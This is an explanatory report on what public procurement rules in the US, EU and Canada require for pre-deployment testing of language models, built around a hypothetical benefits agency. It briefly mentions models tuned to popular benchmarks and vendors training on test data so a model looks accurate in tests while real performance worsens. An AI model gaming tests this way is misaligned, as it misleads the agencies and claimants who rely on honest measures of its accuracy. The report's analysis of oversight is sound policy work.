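# What public procurement rules require in pre-deployment testing of language models

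## How governments buy language models, and where testing can take place

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, using statistical patterns that its developer has extracted from a very large body of writing. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), citing the US Government Accountability Office, reports that federal agencies use such models to summarise reports, track internal programmes, improve their communications and help deliver benefits and services. Few agencies could build a model themselves. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter in *Law and Compliance in AI Security and Data Protection*, explains that only a handful of large companies have the necessary computing power and expertise, and that everybody else uses those companies' models through some product or connection. Governments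 therefore buy models through public procurement, the procedures by which public bodies purchase from outside suppliers, and this is one of the points at which they can insist that somebody check a model before public bodies use it.

Pre-deployment testing means running a system on chosen inputs and judging its outputs before an organisation uses it for real work in a particular setting. Pre-release testing happens earlier, when a developer, and sometimes a government body, tests a model before the developer offers it to anyone. A system is the product built around a model, which is the trained network alone, and includes instructions, filters, reference documents and an interface. The US federal government, the European Union, Canada and the United Kingdom all have rules that affect pre-deployment testing, but they rely on quite different kinds of checks.

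Suppose a benefits agency buys a language model for two jobs. The first is to answer questions from the public, such as whether a student can claim help with rent. The second is to read claim files and draft recommendations on eligibility, which a caseworker accepts or changes. Wrong answers to the public go straight to claimants, who may have no way of noticing the error. The caseworker is responsible for catching wrong recommendations, but also has a queue of other files to review.

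### The stages of a purchase

Procurement procedures differ between countries, but the steps come in much the same order. In the United States, the SBA Office of Advocacy, a federal office for small-business interests, describes the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) as the primary regulation for all agencies that buy from the private sector. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *Friday Flash* (2026) lists separate FAR parts for market research, publicising a contract, standard clauses, disputes and termination.

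During market research, the agency finds out what is on sale. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and agency staff can reach it through a trial account or a shared government platform. One such platform is USAi, which the General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's central buying agency, runs for other agencies. GSA's *Buy SI* page ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the page's term for AI) lists USAi as an evaluation suite. There, GSA advises agencies to try products in a sandbox or a pilot, with a small group of users, before any large purchase. USAi used to be free. *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that, now that agencies must pay, GSA wants to deal with acquisition and testing problems for them. This kind of trial can show the benefits agency whether a general-purpose model can handle questions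 about benefits at all, but not how the agency's own system will behave, because nobody has built that system yet.

The agency next publishes a solicitation, an invitation to bid that states what it wants and how it will choose. An agency that wants test results should ask for them here. It can require each bidder to run a set of questions and submit the answers, or to give agency staff access to run the questions themselves. It can also name a metric (the quantity that the test measures) and a threshold (the value that a system must reach to pass). The vendor (the firm that sells to the government) still controls the model. If the agency adds a test later, a losing bidder may protest that the terms of the competition changed.

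Before signing a contract, the agency can run the same anonymised claim files through each finalist's product. This is probably the fairest comparison it will get, and the last point at which a vendor can lose the sale over a bad result. Once signed, the contract determines what the agency may do. If it doesn't include a right to test the model or to be told about changes to it, the agency has to rely on the vendor's goodwill for both.

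During configuration, which follows the contract award, the agency, the vendor or an integrator (a firm that assembles products from several suppliers) writes the model's instructions, connects it to the benefit regulations and the case database, and sets the filters. The developer or a cloud company usually still hosts the model, but the agency now has a say over most of what surrounds it. Full pre-deployment testing first becomes possible at this stage, because the system that claimants will deal with did not exist before. For example, an excellent model that draws on last year's benefit rates will give outdated answers, and no earlier test could have caught that.

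Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so an agency or its contractor can run a private copy that stays the same until somebody replaces it. With closed models, the agency gets only access. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, has told them not to make vendors disclose model weights, as Federal News Network reported in late 2025.

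An agency can launch a model gradually, first with staff and then with a small share of the public. From then on it monitors the live system, until a new version of the model arrives and it must again consider whether to test before use. When the contract comes up for renewal, the agency regains some of the bargaining power it had before the award, and it can use any records of errors it has kept.

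### Why a language model is hard to specify

This sequence suits ordinary software fairly well. A program that calculates housing support takes income, rent and household size, and must return the amount the regulations prescribe. The agency can state that requirement in the solicitation, and a tester can check the program against worked cases.

Nobody can write the equivalent list for a language model. A Council of Europe draft on data protection notes that a single model can generate content, summarise, support decisions and converse, and that several of its features strain traditional safeguards, including probabilistic outputs and continuous adaptation. Even for the benefits agency's two jobs, good answers to general questions about housing support are little evidence of whether the same model will spot a missing payslip on page 40 of a claim file. Each use needs its own test, and staff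 tend to find further uses once they have access.

Hickok also points out that these models incorporate randomness, so the same request for a story can produce a thousand different stories. This randomness makes errors harder to find in testing. If a system gets the question about student rent wrong one time in twenty, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer, and a tester who asks twenty times has only a 64% chance of seeing the error at least once. A buyer can ask for settings that reduce the randomness, but a small change in a claimant's wording may still change the answer.

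A test result applies to one version of a model in one configuration, and the vendor can change the model during the contract. GSA's new contract clause for language models, effective October 19, 2026, partly addresses this. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that materially increases bias in the outputs, weakens safeguards or degrades performance or truthfulness. This is useful, but it depends on the contractor recognising the harm. A firm that has never seen the agency's claim files may update a model in good faith, find it better on every measure it tracks, and not know that the drafts on disability claims have become worse.

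The last difficulty is that the seller may know little about the model. GSA's buying page directs agencies to resellers for Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok. OMB acknowledges, in the memo quoted by Federal News Network, that firms closer to the original developer generally have more information and that what a third party can supply depends on the developer's willingness to help. When GSA consulted on its clause in the summer of 2026, companies disagreed sharply over who should be responsible for a model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reported that Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other firms' models, called it irrational to hold such a seller to the clause's standards for models outside its control. Nvidia objected that the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who never handle government data. The law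 firm Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* added that some AI providers have no contract with the government and may not know that they are supporting a government contract.

These complaints have some force, and they also describe a problem for the buyer. The agency's contract is with a firm that may be unable to explain the model, and the firm that trained the model may owe the agency nothing directly. GSA's final text leaves the prime contractor responsible and requires "best efforts" in vetting subcontractors. This settles whom the agency can hold liable, but it doesn't give the reseller any more information about how the developer tested the model.

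### Tests, documents, assessments and verification

AI rules apply words like "evaluation" and "assessment" to very different activities, so readers can easily mistake a requirement to complete a form for a requirement to run a test.

A test produces a result that could have come out badly. For the drafting job, agency staff might run the configured system on 500 closed claims for which senior caseworkers have confirmed the correct outcomes, then count the wrong recommendations.

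Test documents describe testing that someone other than the buyer did. The usual example is the model card or system card, in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model or system and what its limits are. The developer chooses the tests and the level of detail. Hickok complains that federal policy sets no minimum level of detail for these cards, and that companies can tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) while problems persist in real use. Even when the developer reports honestly, the card will rarely cover a specific use such as housing support.

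An impact assessment is a written analysis of a system's purpose, likely effects and safeguards. The benefits agency's assessment might deal carefully with claimants who read poorly, or with how to appeal a decision, and contain no test results. That is not necessarily a defect, because nobody can decide from an error rate alone whether the agency should use a model for eligibility at all. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could decide that well without one.

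Independent verification means that someone who did not build, sell or choose the system checks the work. That person could rerun the 500 claims, try to reproduce the scores on a model card, or find out whether the safeguards described in an impact assessment are in place.

According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), GSA's clause requires the contractor to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", the federal government's standards of truthfulness and political neutrality for language models. This requirement yields a document, not a test. The clause also reserves the government's right to test the model through automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, but reserving that right does not oblige any agency to use it.

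### Rules on buying, rules on use, and how far they bind

Rules on buying apply when an agency purchases a system, and they reach the vendor through the solicitation and the contract. Rules on use cover an agency's operation of a system, whether or not it bought the system. OMB issued separate memos for the two in 2025, M-25-22 on acquisition and M-25-21 on use.

The difference matters most when no purchase takes place. A vendor may add a chatbot to office software that the benefits agency bought years ago, and GSA reminds agencies on its buying page that they might already have AI through their existing tools. A rule on use applies from the first day that caseworkers rely on the chatbot, whereas a rule on buying may not apply until the software contract comes up for renewal. But a rule on use may leave a programme office with a duty to test after colleagues in procurement have signed a contract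 that gives the office no means of testing.

Rules also differ in legal force. Legislation such as the EU's AI Act binds everyone it covers, whether or not a contract mentions it. The FAR is also binding, and the agencies that write it propose changes publicly before adopting them. An OMB memo is executive policy that directs agencies, and the White House can replace it with another memo. Jose Arrieta, a former federal acquisition official, told Federal News Network that OMB had used acquisition policy instead of issuing a rule for language models, and he wondered whether agencies would behave differently as a result.

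GSA issued its clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that takes effect before formal rulemaking. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulation, and GSA (2026) instructs contracting staff to follow a deviation in place of the codified wording. Once in a contract, the clause binds the vendor and overrides the vendor's own terms of service where the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Ordinarily, only the parties to a contract can enforce its terms, so if the agency never exercises its right to assess the model, a claimant who received a wrong answer cannot exercise it instead.

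Guidance has the least force. GSA sensibly advises agencies to run a pilot before a large purchase, but an agency that skips the pilot faces no consequences.

### The OneGov agreements

In August 2025 GSA added Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT to its Multiple Award Schedule (FedScoop), a long-term contract under which agencies buy commercial products from pre-approved vendors (MeriTalk). Very low prices followed under OneGov, a programme in which GSA negotiates for the whole government. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), Anthropic matched that price for Claude, and Google offered Gemini for Government at $0.47 (GSA, 2025). xAI agreed to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency over 18 months. Within a few months 43 agencies had signed up.

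GSA presented this as a chance to experiment. Laura Stanton, then deputy commissioner of its acquisition service, said the prices let agencies try technology that might previously have been too expensive, or that they could have tried with only a very small group of users. A year later, GSA's announcement of a new OpenAI agreement quoted her as saying that agencies had wanted to try new technologies "before committing to a lengthy acquisition".

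With a one-dollar licence, an agency can build test questions from its own work and take more time to run them than most solicitations allow. But staff with an enterprise licence can also use the product for real work on the first morning, and the low price doesn't oblige anyone to measure errors before then. In announcing its new OpenAI agreement, GSA credited the AI deals with about $1.4 billion in savings and wider access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees, but gave no figure for how accurately the models did any agency's work.

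The introductory offers have since begun to give way to ordinary commercial terms. OpenAI now gives a 50% discount on usage until December 2028 and Anthropic 40% until January 2029, while Google has extended its $0.47 offer twice, most recently to February 28, 2027, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). In principle, an agency can review the evidence at renewal and decline to renew, but by then agencies were contending with dependency on the promotional prices, according to *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026). An agency whose staff have spent a year getting used to one model is also poorly placed to refuse it.

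A OneGov order shortens the whole process for the benefits agency, because GSA has already surveyed the market, chosen the vendors and negotiated the terms. GSA did this without a particular use in mind, such as eligibility for housing support, and the agency becomes involved only at configuration. Any obligation to test its two uses before launch will therefore have to come mainly from the rules on use, which treat some uses differently from others.

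## Which uses must be tested at all

The rules on use in the United States, the European Union and Canada require testing only for uses that meet a threshold. Both of the benefits agency's uses are close to these thresholds, because the chatbot gives advice but decides nothing, and the drafting tool proposes an outcome that a caseworker still has to approve. Whether either use needs a test therefore depends on a few words of official text. UK central government has no comparable general trigger, so a department there has to derive any duty to test from equality law and other general obligations, which apply with or without a language model.

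### "Principal basis" in the United States

In the US, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo on use known as M-25-21, requires agencies to carry out pre-deployment testing, an impact assessment and several other minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of six interests. The ones relevant to a benefits agency are civil rights and privacy, access to programmes such as housing, and access to critical government services. The other three concern health, infrastructure and strategic assets.

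OMB doesn't define "a principal basis". The "a" suggests that a decision can have several, so a model need not be the only reason for an outcome, or even the main one. But the memo doesn't specify how much influence is enough.

OMB lists 15 categories of use that it presumes to be high-impact. They include deciding requests for critical benefits, checking whether people remain eligible, detecting benefit fraud, and preparing risk assessments of foreign nationals in asylum cases. The list also includes translation when the result is legally binding or "for an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action".

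An agency can rebut the presumption. An official writes to the agency's chief AI officer to explain why the use doesn't meet the definition, and the agency publishes a summary of the reasons. The chief AI officer can reverse the conclusion at any time, and must show the document to OMB on request.

The list is poorly drafted because OMB presumes high impact only where the AI already "serves as a principal basis" for an agency decision, which is the point in dispute. An official who believes a summary is never a principal basis could conclude that the presumption doesn't apply and document nothing. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, takes a more sensible view in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). It presumes that résumé screening is high-impact because the output may serve as a principal basis, so an agency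 that disagrees must document why.

In its memo, OPM also tries to define "principal basis" in detail, though only for hiring. OPM notes that it consulted OMB but that the views are not OMB determinations. In OPM's view, an AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting material, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the work, because the official's own review then justifies the decision. If officials merely ratify what the AI produces, the use is high-impact, even if the written procedure includes a review step. On this reading, an agency can keep résumé screening, candidate summaries and even AI scoring below the high-impact threshold if officials actually do this review.

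Pilots of even high-impact AI are exempt from testing if they are of "limited scale and duration", the chief AI officer certifies them, people can opt out where possible, and the agency follows the minimum practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of users or months for a pilot. The benefits agency could therefore try its drafting tool on real claims in one regional office before anyone has tested it.

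A chief AI officer may also waive one or more of the practices, including testing. The officer must first assess the particular system and its context in writing, and find that compliance would make people less safe or weaken their rights overall, or would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must recertify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. Intelligence agencies need not follow the minimum practices, although OMB encourages them to.

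### Listed uses and the "preparatory task" in the European Union

Annex III of the AI Act names eight areas and the particular uses within each that count as high-risk. For public bodies, the most important are assessing people's eligibility for essential public benefits and services, granting or withdrawing those benefits, and helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications. The annex also covers specified uses in policing, courts, education, recruitment and emergency dispatch. From 2 December 2027, a provider must ensure that a system intended for a listed use meets the Act's requirements before selling it or putting it into service.

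Article 6(3) then lets some of these systems out again. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out four conditions, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by correcting the grammar of a finished decision.
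- It detects departures from past patterns of decisions, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs "a preparatory task to an assessment", such as indexing or searching a file.

The reasoning behind all four is that such a system does not materially influence the outcome. The Commission wants providers to read them narrowly. General information about the relevant law can count as preparation, but a specific recommendation on a case cannot.

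A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. In the Commission's example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past recruitment decisions loses the exception if it also evaluates the recruiters. By the same logic, a tool that summarises a claimant's medical report probably does not profile the claimant, but it probably does if it also assesses whether they are likely to return to work.

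The provider decides whether its system qualifies. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, which the European Commission encourages public buyers to check. National market surveillance authorities can re-examine the classification and penalise a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. The Commission published these guidelines for consultation on 19 May 2026. They are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The July 2026 amendments to the Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), added paragraphs to Article 6 on the safety components of products but did not change the four conditions.

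### Making or supporting a decision in Canada

Canada's threshold is much lower. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in the version in force in 2024, applied to any tool that a department used to make "an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client". An administrative decision is one that may affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it "makes or supports decisions at any point in the decision-making process".

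The guide lists summaries, scores and recommendations as partial automation, even when an officer makes the final decision, so it is hard to argue that a model is exempt because it only helps. The directive can also cover simple software, because it applies to any system that replaces or assists human judgment, whatever the technology. It does not cover a program that applies a statutory minimum age of 18, because applying that rule requires no judgment.

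Canada and the United States differ most clearly on pilots. Canada's rules cover a small pilot once its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients, and exempt only research and experiments that affect no real client. The benefits agency's regional trial could go ahead untested under M-25-21, but it would have to comply with the Canadian rules.

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency. It doesn't cover systems from before April 2020 unless a department significantly modifies them. It also excludes national security systems, though the government wants departments to comply as far as they can without compromising security. A department can also seek an exception from a central review board, with the approval of a senior official and its chief information officer.

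### Five cases

The table applies the three definitions to five common uses. "Yes" means the system falls under the rules that require testing, subject to any pilot exemption or waiver. "Probably" means the wording supports that result but no official example confirms it. The US entries for summaries and recommendations assume that OPM's reading for hiring also applies to benefits.

| Use | United States | European Union | Canada |
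|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that answers the public's questions | Probably no, unless its answers control who can apply | No for general questions and help with forms; probably yes if it evaluates one person's eligibility | No if it directs people to websites; probably yes if it assesses a client's situation |
| Tool that summarises case files | No if an official independently reviews the file; yes if staff rely on the summary | No if the summary is neutral and the caseworker reviews the information; yes if it is part of a tool that recommends outcomes | Yes |
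| Drafted eligibility recommendation | Presumed yes; the agency can rebut this by documenting independent review | Yes | Yes |
| Translation in an asylum interview | Presumed yes | No for translating transcripts; unsettled for live interpreting | Probably yes, because it gives the officer information for the decision |
| Assistant in office software | No for routine drafting; yes if its output becomes a principal basis for a decision about someone | Depends on how the provider describes and markets it | No for routine drafting; yes if it summarises or recommends in a client's case |

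The drafted recommendation is the easiest of the five uses to classify. One of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system analyses a claim for unemployment benefit and recommends an outcome to a case handler. The Commission also assesses combined systems as a whole, so if the benefits agency's tool summarises a claim and then recommends a decision, the vendor can't obtain an exemption for the summary by calling it a separate module.

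For translation, the American rule is stricter than the European one. The way OPM avoids the testing requirement depends on an official who can check the underlying record. An asylum officer who doesn't speak the applicant's language can't do that, because the officer can read only the translation. The Commission nevertheless treats translating interview transcripts as preparatory. In its examples on benefits, it reasons that translating an application is unavoidable but not decisive.

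That reasoning is hard to accept for asylum cases, which can depend on whether the applicant's account is consistent. Suppose an applicant gives the same date in two interviews and the model mistranslates it once. A second tool, of a type the Commission also exempts, highlights differences in wording between her statements. The officer now sees a contradiction created by the translation. If a vendor sold the two tools as one product, the Commission would consider their joint effect, but tools bought separately could probably each keep their exemption.

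Under the US rules, a caseworker who asks the office assistant in a word processor whether a claim should succeed, and follows the answer, has probably created a high-impact use. M-25-21 takes its definition of "AI system" from a statute that excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, "such as a word processor". But OMB defines high-impact AI by its output and uses the broader term "AI", so the exclusion probably does not apply.

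OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) separates everyday uses, such as managing help-desk tickets and booking travel, from those that agencies must report individually in their annual inventories. An agency that thinks of its assistant as an everyday tool has no particular reason to ask what caseworkers do with it, and may never find out.

In the EU, whether a general-purpose product counts as high-risk depends largely on how its provider markets it. The European Commission would treat the product as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. If the provider does exclude them properly, an agency that changes the product's purpose to assessing claims may take on the provider's obligations. Few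 programme managers are likely to expect that switching on a feature could have this effect.

### Whether the commonest uses escape

Critics argue that rules of this kind miss how public bodies use automation. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examined EU data protection law and the AI Act, which was not yet final, with a focus on migration and asylum. She argues that the legal categories fail to capture most real cases, in which automated systems take over segments of a decision without replacing the official. Language models fit that description well because they summarise, draft, translate and answer questions. The table shows that the terms "principal basis" and "preparatory task" can exempt much of this work from testing.

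The criticism is strongest for summaries. The Commission exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision, provided the case handler reviews the relevant information in the reports. Yet it does not treat a tool as narrowly procedural if the tool labels material "useful" or "less useful", and it exempts a tool that organises an asylum file only if the tool omits nothing. Every summary omits something, and a model that leaves a payslip out of its summary of a claim has in effect classed the payslip as less useful, without a label that the caseworker could question.

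A system loses the exemption for neutral summaries of asylum interviews if it adds elements that are not in the applicant's statements. Language models are known to do this by accident, and the obvious way to find out how often a particular model does it is to test it. A provider that assumes the exemption applies may therefore skip the tests that would show whether its system qualifies.

The argument for exempting some uses is proportionality. Staff use the same models to summarise news articles, tidy up minutes and draft emails, and formally testing each of those uses would take effort that agencies should spend on testing uses in benefits and asylum. Even Canada, which has the broadest trigger of the three, exempts brainstorming, routine drafting and summaries of unclassified news. OMB asks for practices in proportion to the anticipated risk, and the Commission defends its short list on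 the same ground. This argument seems to justify exempting the minutes of a meeting, but not the summary of a disability claim.

M-25-21 doesn't let an agency avoid the rule just by putting a person in charge. A use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight for the decision or action". The Commission similarly rejects the idea that a provider can exempt a system merely by requiring human involvement. Otherwise, a vendor could escape the rules by adding a signature line to a finished decision and calling it advice.

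Still, both OPM's conditions and the Commission's examples depend on human review in which an official actually examines the source material. OPM is right to distinguish independent review from ratification, but which one happens depends on how caseworkers behave when the queue is long. An agency that follows the rules has to make its determination before launch, when it hasn't yet seen them use the tool. There is also an incentive to stop reading the file, because that is when a summariser saves the most time, but the argument for exempting the summariser fails if caseworkers do so.

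The size of the problem depends on how often caseworkers rely on the summary without opening the full file. If a tool omits a decisive document from 2% of 10,000 claims, 200 summaries are misleading. If caseworkers open the full file in only a quarter of cases, whether or not the summary is sound, about 150 of those omissions will go unnoticed. An agency could measure this before relying on the exemption by planting known omissions in a set of summaries and counting how many its caseworkers catch. M-25-21 doesn't require that, but OPM comes fairly close for résumé screening. It expects agencies to establish accuracy through sampling and quality assurance, and its model wording for a determination includes a promise to revisit the conclusion if tests or audits show that review isn't working.

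Canada's threshold is better for summaries of individual cases. It covers any system that supports the decision, so a department doesn't have to predict how carefully its officers will read the summaries. The requirements then vary with the system's impact level. However, some harmless tools will need more paperwork.

None of the three covers the public chatbot. Their definitions focus on decisions that officials make, but a chatbot that answers general questions leaves the claimant to decide whether to apply. If it wrongly tells a student that she can't claim help with rent, she may never apply, so the agency makes no decision that she could appeal.

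## United States: testing by the agency that will use the model

OMB presumes that the benefits agency's drafting tool is high-impact. Unless the agency rebuts that presumption or its chief AI officer grants a waiver, it must follow the seven minimum practices in section 4(b) of M-25-21. Five mainly apply once the tool is in use: monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals, and feedback from users and the public. The other two, pre-deployment testing and an AI impact assessment, come before launch. OMB assigns both to the agency that will use the model, so the benefits agency can't rely only on tests the developer ran before release.

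### What the agency has to test

The testing requirement is two sentences long. In the first, OMB tells agencies to "develop pre-deployment testing", prepare risk mitigation plans "that reflect expected real-world outcomes", and identify the benefits they expect. OMB seems to require agencies to run the tests as well. The word "develop" alone doesn't require that, but OMB's heading for the practice is "Conduct Pre-Deployment Testing".

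OMB doesn't define "expected real-world outcomes", but the natural reading is that the test should resemble the work. For the drafting tool, the outcomes are right and wrong recommendations on actual claims, so the agency would want to test it on closed files with crooked scans and missing pages rather than a vendor's tidy demonstration examples. The grammar leaves it somewhat unclear whether the phrase applies to the test or only to the mitigation plan, but a sensible agency would apply it to both.

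OMB doesn't list what belongs in the mitigation plan. Presumably the plan should address any problems the test finds. For instance, if the tool overlooks documents near the end of long files, the agency might send those files straight to a caseworker. Elsewhere in the memo, OMB requires a plan to stop using high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level", and tells agencies to stop using it if they can't properly mitigate the risks. Each agency decides what level is appropriate, and may do so after seeing the test results.

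The second sentence covers agencies without access to the source code, model or data, as is usual for buyers of a closed model. These agencies must use other methods, and OMB gives two examples.

One way to test a model is to query the service and observe the outputs, as the benefits agency would do in its test on 500 closed claims. This suits language models well because an agency can count wrong recommendations without knowing how the model works internally. It is less useful for explaining why the errors occur or for predicting how the tool will handle a kind of claim that nobody thought to include.

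The other method is for the agency to give the vendor evaluation data and receive the results. This is weaker because the vendor sees the questions. It could run the test several times and report the best run, and even an honest vendor may be tempted to fix the specific failures it finds but not the general weakness. In a separate part of the memo, OMB encourages agencies, "where practicable", to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data, and warns in a footnote that such training can make a model look accurate in tests while its real-world performance gets worse. But OMB does not require this check, and the testing practice itself does not include it. An agency that has to use this method can at least withhold the correct answers and send new claims each time.

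### The seven-part impact assessment

The agency must complete the impact assessment before it deploys the tool, and update it periodically. It has seven parts:

1. The purpose and expected benefit, supported by "specific metrics or qualitative analysis" and compared with the agency's existing process.
2. The quality and suitability of the data and the model's capability, with a summary of the data behind the system's design, training, testing and operation. Where applicable, the summary describes any information about groups that federal discrimination law protects.
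3. The possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned measures against harms such as unlawful discrimination.
4. A schedule for reassessment, and procedures for reassessing and testing the system after significant modifications.
5. The direct costs and any expected savings.
6. The results of a review by someone in the agency who was not involved in the development.
7. The signature of the person who accepts the risk.

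None of these parts requires the results of the pre-deployment test. The first accepts qualitative analysis in place of a metric. The second comes closest, but it requires only a summary of the test data, not a score. An agency could therefore complete the assessment without recording an error rate. The internal reviewer has to identify concerns or gaps in the assessment, so the reviewer could also finish without seeing how the tool performed.

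OMB wants officials "at the lowest appropriate level" to sign to accept the risk, and encourages agencies to choose people who are accountable for the programme's outcome. This makes some sense, because the head of the housing support programme understands the claims and will have to answer for mistakes, but that person may also be under the most pressure to clear the backlog. Whoever signs must receive the reviewer's comments, but OMB doesn't require them to respond.

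OMB sets no metric, threshold or sample size for either practice. The benefits agency may count wrong recommendations or ask caseworkers whether they found the drafts useful. OMB also does not require a comparison between groups. The agency has to discuss discrimination in the assessment, but it can do that without checking, for example, whether the tool makes more mistakes on claims from older people than from younger people.

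### What OMB changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a Biden administration memo known as M-24-10. The table compares the two memos on testing, independent evaluation and demographic disparities. The 2024 clauses on disparities applied to AI that affected people's rights, which would have included AI used in benefits decisions.

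| M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| **Real-world testing** | | |
| Agencies must test that the AI "will work in its intended real-world context" | Agencies must develop testing and plans that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" | Weakened |
| Test conditions should mirror deployment as closely as possible | OMB encourages real-world testing of purchased AI where practicable | Weakened |
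| Tests should follow best practice in the field and take account of feedback from staff and affected people | A separate practice covers feedback, with no link to testing | Dropped from testing |
| Results should show that the AI brings its benefits and that the agency has reduced the risks enough, "or else the agency should not use the AI" | No condition on test results; agencies must stop if proper mitigation is impossible | Dropped as a condition of launch |
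| Agencies without access must query the service, send data to the vendor, or use a similar method | Almost identical wording | Kept |
| Agencies must repeat real-world testing at least yearly and after significant modifications | Agencies set their own schedule | Weakened |
| **Independent evaluation** | | |
| The reviewer must not have been directly involved in development | Same rule, for a reviewer within the agency | Kept |
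| The reviewer must examine the test results and check that the system works as intended | The reviewer identifies concerns or gaps in the impact assessment | Weakened |
| The evaluation must form part of a release or oversight process | The comments go to the official who accepts the risk | Replaced |
| **Demographic disparities** | | |
| Agencies must record their use of data on protected groups | Agencies must describe such data where applicable | Kept |
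| Agencies should check whether other attributes act as proxies for protected ones | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Agencies must assess whether performance differs significantly between groups | No equivalent | Dropped |
| Agencies must mitigate disparities that lead to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias | Agencies must describe planned mitigation of anticipated harms | Weakened |
| Agencies must stop using the AI for decisions if they can't adequately mitigate the risk of discrimination | Only the general duty to stop if proper mitigation is impossible | Weakened |

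The two most serious losses in M-25-21 are the condition on test results and the comparison between groups. Under M-24-10, an agency whose test went badly was not supposed to launch, although OMB wrote only "should". Under M-25-21, the responsible official can accept the risk and sign off despite a poor result. An agency that never compares groups may not learn of a disparity that it would have to address if it knew.

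In 2024, OMB encouraged agencies to use pilots, with strong monitoring, as the last stage of testing before a wider release. Its 2025 memo, M-25-21, exempts qualifying pilots from testing.

The impact assessment had only three parts under M-24-10. OMB made it longer by adding the costs and the signature, among other things. OMB also removed the instruction to consider how the system might fail and the instruction not to use AI unless its benefits "meaningfully outweigh the risks".

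OMB's 2024 memo did not define "adequate testing" or "significant disparities", and it set no sample size or pass mark. Agencies also had little time to apply it. They had to follow its practices by December 1, 2024, though they could request extensions of up to a year, and OMB rescinded the memo on April 3, 2025. There is little basis for saying that its stricter wording would have produced better tests.

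Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* described M-25-21 as similar to its predecessor. In IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called the 2025 memos a "refinement and iteration" of existing policy. Goodman (2025) wrote in *Accelerating AI in the US Government* that the new purchasing memo "all but erases" the old one and that the earlier testing requirements were gone. That goes too far, because the purchasing memo obliges agencies to write M-25-21's practices into their contracts. But the case for continuity depends on comparing the headings. M-25-21 keeps "testing", "impact assessment" and "independent review" but drops several of the sentences that specified what an agency had to do under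 them.

### What the purchasing memo adds

An agency can test a model only with the access its contract allows. OMB's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), addresses this. It covers contracts resulting from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts if an agency exercises an option to extend them after that date. Its testing provisions become firmer as the purchase proceeds.

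During market research, agencies *should* seek detailed demonstrations and tests, "where practicable", in conditions close to those of actual use. In the solicitation, they *must* disclose, "when practicable", whether they expect a high-impact use, so that bidders know whether M-25-21's practices will apply. A footnote in M-25-22 paraphrases the definition of high-impact AI as output that is "the primary basis" for a decision, where M-25-21 has "a principal basis". Purchasing staff who read only the footnote may interpret high-impact use too narrowly.

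When agencies evaluate bids, they *must* test the proposed products "to the greatest extent practicable", and *should* consider building a test environment on their own networks. In its summary of the memo, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) lists testing before award among the steps agencies "are encouraged to" take. If Congress's auditors read this qualified "must" as encouragement, a busy contracting office probably will too.

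The contract terms are stricter. Agencies must secure the ability to evaluate the system regularly, and the vendor must provide the access and time that an independent evaluation needs. The contract must describe the vendor's own testing procedures. When an agency runs an independent evaluation, it must use data that it has defined itself. OMB recommends, but does not require, that the vendor have no access to those data and that the data be as similar as possible to those in live use.

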